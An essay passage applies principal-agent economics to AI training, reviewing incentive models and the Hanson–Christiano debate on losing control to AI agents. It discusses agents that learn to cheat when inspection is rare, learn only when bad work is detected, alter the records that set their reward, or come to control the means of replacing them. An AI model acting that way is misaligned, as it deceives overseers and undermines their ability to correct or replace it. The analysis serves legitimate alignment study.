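All of these have counterparts in training. If owners give rebuilt systems an average of 4.6 and patched ones 4.0, regardless of which the shop needed, an agent will learn to rebuild everything. The developer could subtract the average for each type of job from its ratings, which is roughly what equal margins do. She could also have one model decide what a shop needs and reward it separately from the model that does the work. Verifiability is fairly easy to arrange because a program can record every change to the code.

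Liability is harder to copy because it depends on the customer knowing that the work failed. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the customer learns whether the problem has gone away, but the shop owner whose system loses one order in fifty doesn't know about the losses, so she doesn't know that she has a claim.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A worker who has read his contract can respond to a penalty he has never suffered. Holmström notes that even a very small chance of inspection can be enough if the inspection is precise and the penalty severe. Training, however, responds to the rewards an agent actually receives. Suppose a developer inspects one job in 10,000 and subtracts 50,000 points for cheating. The expected penalty is 5 points per dishonest job, which would deter a worker who stands to gain 3 points from each. But there is an 82% chance (0.9999^2000) that none of an agent's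 first 2,000 dishonest jobs is inspected, in which case training only reinforces the cheating. An agent that understands the rules might anticipate the penalty, but the developer can't count on this.

The standard models also treat the worker's preferences as fixed. For example, a driver who pays a speeding fine still wants to get home quickly. Training changes the agent itself, so a developer, unlike an employer, could end up with an agent that wants to do good work. But as with penalties for concealment, training could also produce an agent that has only learned when bad work is likely to be detected.

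The analogy is also weak when the expert is indifferent between actions. Under a fixed fee, Holmström and Milgrom's contractor is equally happy with many ways of dividing his time, and the model assumes that he then does what the principal prefers. Similarly, the garage with equal margins has no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Training doesn't supply the goodwill that the model assumes. When two actions earn the same average reward, the ratings don't push the agent towards the better one, so the developer has to rely on habits that the agent learned earlier.

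Some results depend on the worker's dislike of risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a worker who doesn't mind risk, because the principal can in effect sell him the business and let him bear the consequences. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so an AI agent resembles such a worker. Its indifference to risk would solve the developer's problem if she could set the reward equal to true quality, but she can't measure true quality. Holmström and Milgrom make the same point about people. Their two-task problem remains even without risk aversion when the principal can't observe her benefit well enough to hand it over to the worker. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews six models from the 1990s that leave out risk aversion, including ones about subjective assessment and getting only what you pay for. Those models are better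 guides to training than the example of the repairman, whose effort fell because he disliked risk.

An AI agent can't usually resign for a better offer, so the model of deferred pay doesn't need the constraint that the job be at least as good for the worker as the alternatives. Without that constraint, the early payment in the model has no purpose.

Unlike human experts, a model can be copied. A driver who doubts one garage can try another, where the mechanic may have different habits, but a second copy of the same model is likely to overlook the same fault. However, a developer can give a thousand copies the same job under slightly different conditions and compare the results, which no employer can do with staff.

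Finally, these models assume that the contract's terms hold. In Holmström's model, the principal knows every action open to the worker, and the two agree on how likely each result is. An agent much more capable than its principal may find actions the principal has never considered, including ways to change the record that determines its reward, and no pay rule in the model covers that case.

### The dispute over what the literature says about AI

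In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare rewards for AI systems to contracts, because neither can cover every circumstance. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path if the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker would walk round it, because he knows what people generally expect and that courts and colleagues would hold him to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that economics can help with the design of rewards, but that AI systems will also need some way to learn and follow the norms that complete human contracts. The reputations of workers and employers also help to fill the gaps in contracts. Holmström observes that firms often judge staff on information that no contract mentions, and that they keep such unwritten promises to protect their name in the labour market.

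The economist Robin Hanson used the same literature to argue against alarm. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he replied to Christiano's prediction that people could gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old who has to hire people to manage her wealth. He argued that it is far from obvious that more capable managers would leave her worse off, and he suspected they would leave her better off.

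Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found that the literature doesn't contradict Christiano's story but has little bearing on it. Its models rarely include a principal who is much less capable than her agent, and they usually assume that somebody will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson still thought economists could usefully extend the models to study how much AI agents might gain at their principals' expense, gains that could be harmful without being catastrophic.

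In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano called the metaphor of a bad employee "not that bad", and said that this view might separate him from some other alignment researchers. His main reservation was about how many such employees there might be. He imagined a world with ten bad employees for every person, doing nearly all the important mental work, including most of the work of armies. People might have no comparably efficient alternative to delegating to them. By the time anyone noticed a serious problem, the employees might control the means of replacing them. He compared the likely result to a very rich person whose subordinates accept every instruction, after which nothing seems to happen and he can't find out whom to hold accountable.

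So Hanson and Christiano disagree partly about who else the client can turn to. Hanson's heiress can dismiss a manager, hire a rival and go to court. Christiano worries about a world where AI systems also do the work of the rivals and the court. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt takes a middle position. He uses the economics and law of agency to identify the problems, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as usual on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

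Both sides could be right about the shop. One judge described earlier caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. If the weaker agent is wrong half the time, the judge misses an error in 16% of cases. If the stronger agent is wrong 10% of the time, the judge misses an error in about 8%, so the owner is better off with the stronger agent even though the judge catches a much smaller share of its mistakes. She would be worse off with it if it were wrong more than about 19% of the time. This assumes that an undetected error does her the same harm whichever agent makes it, and that she can still replace the agent afterwards.
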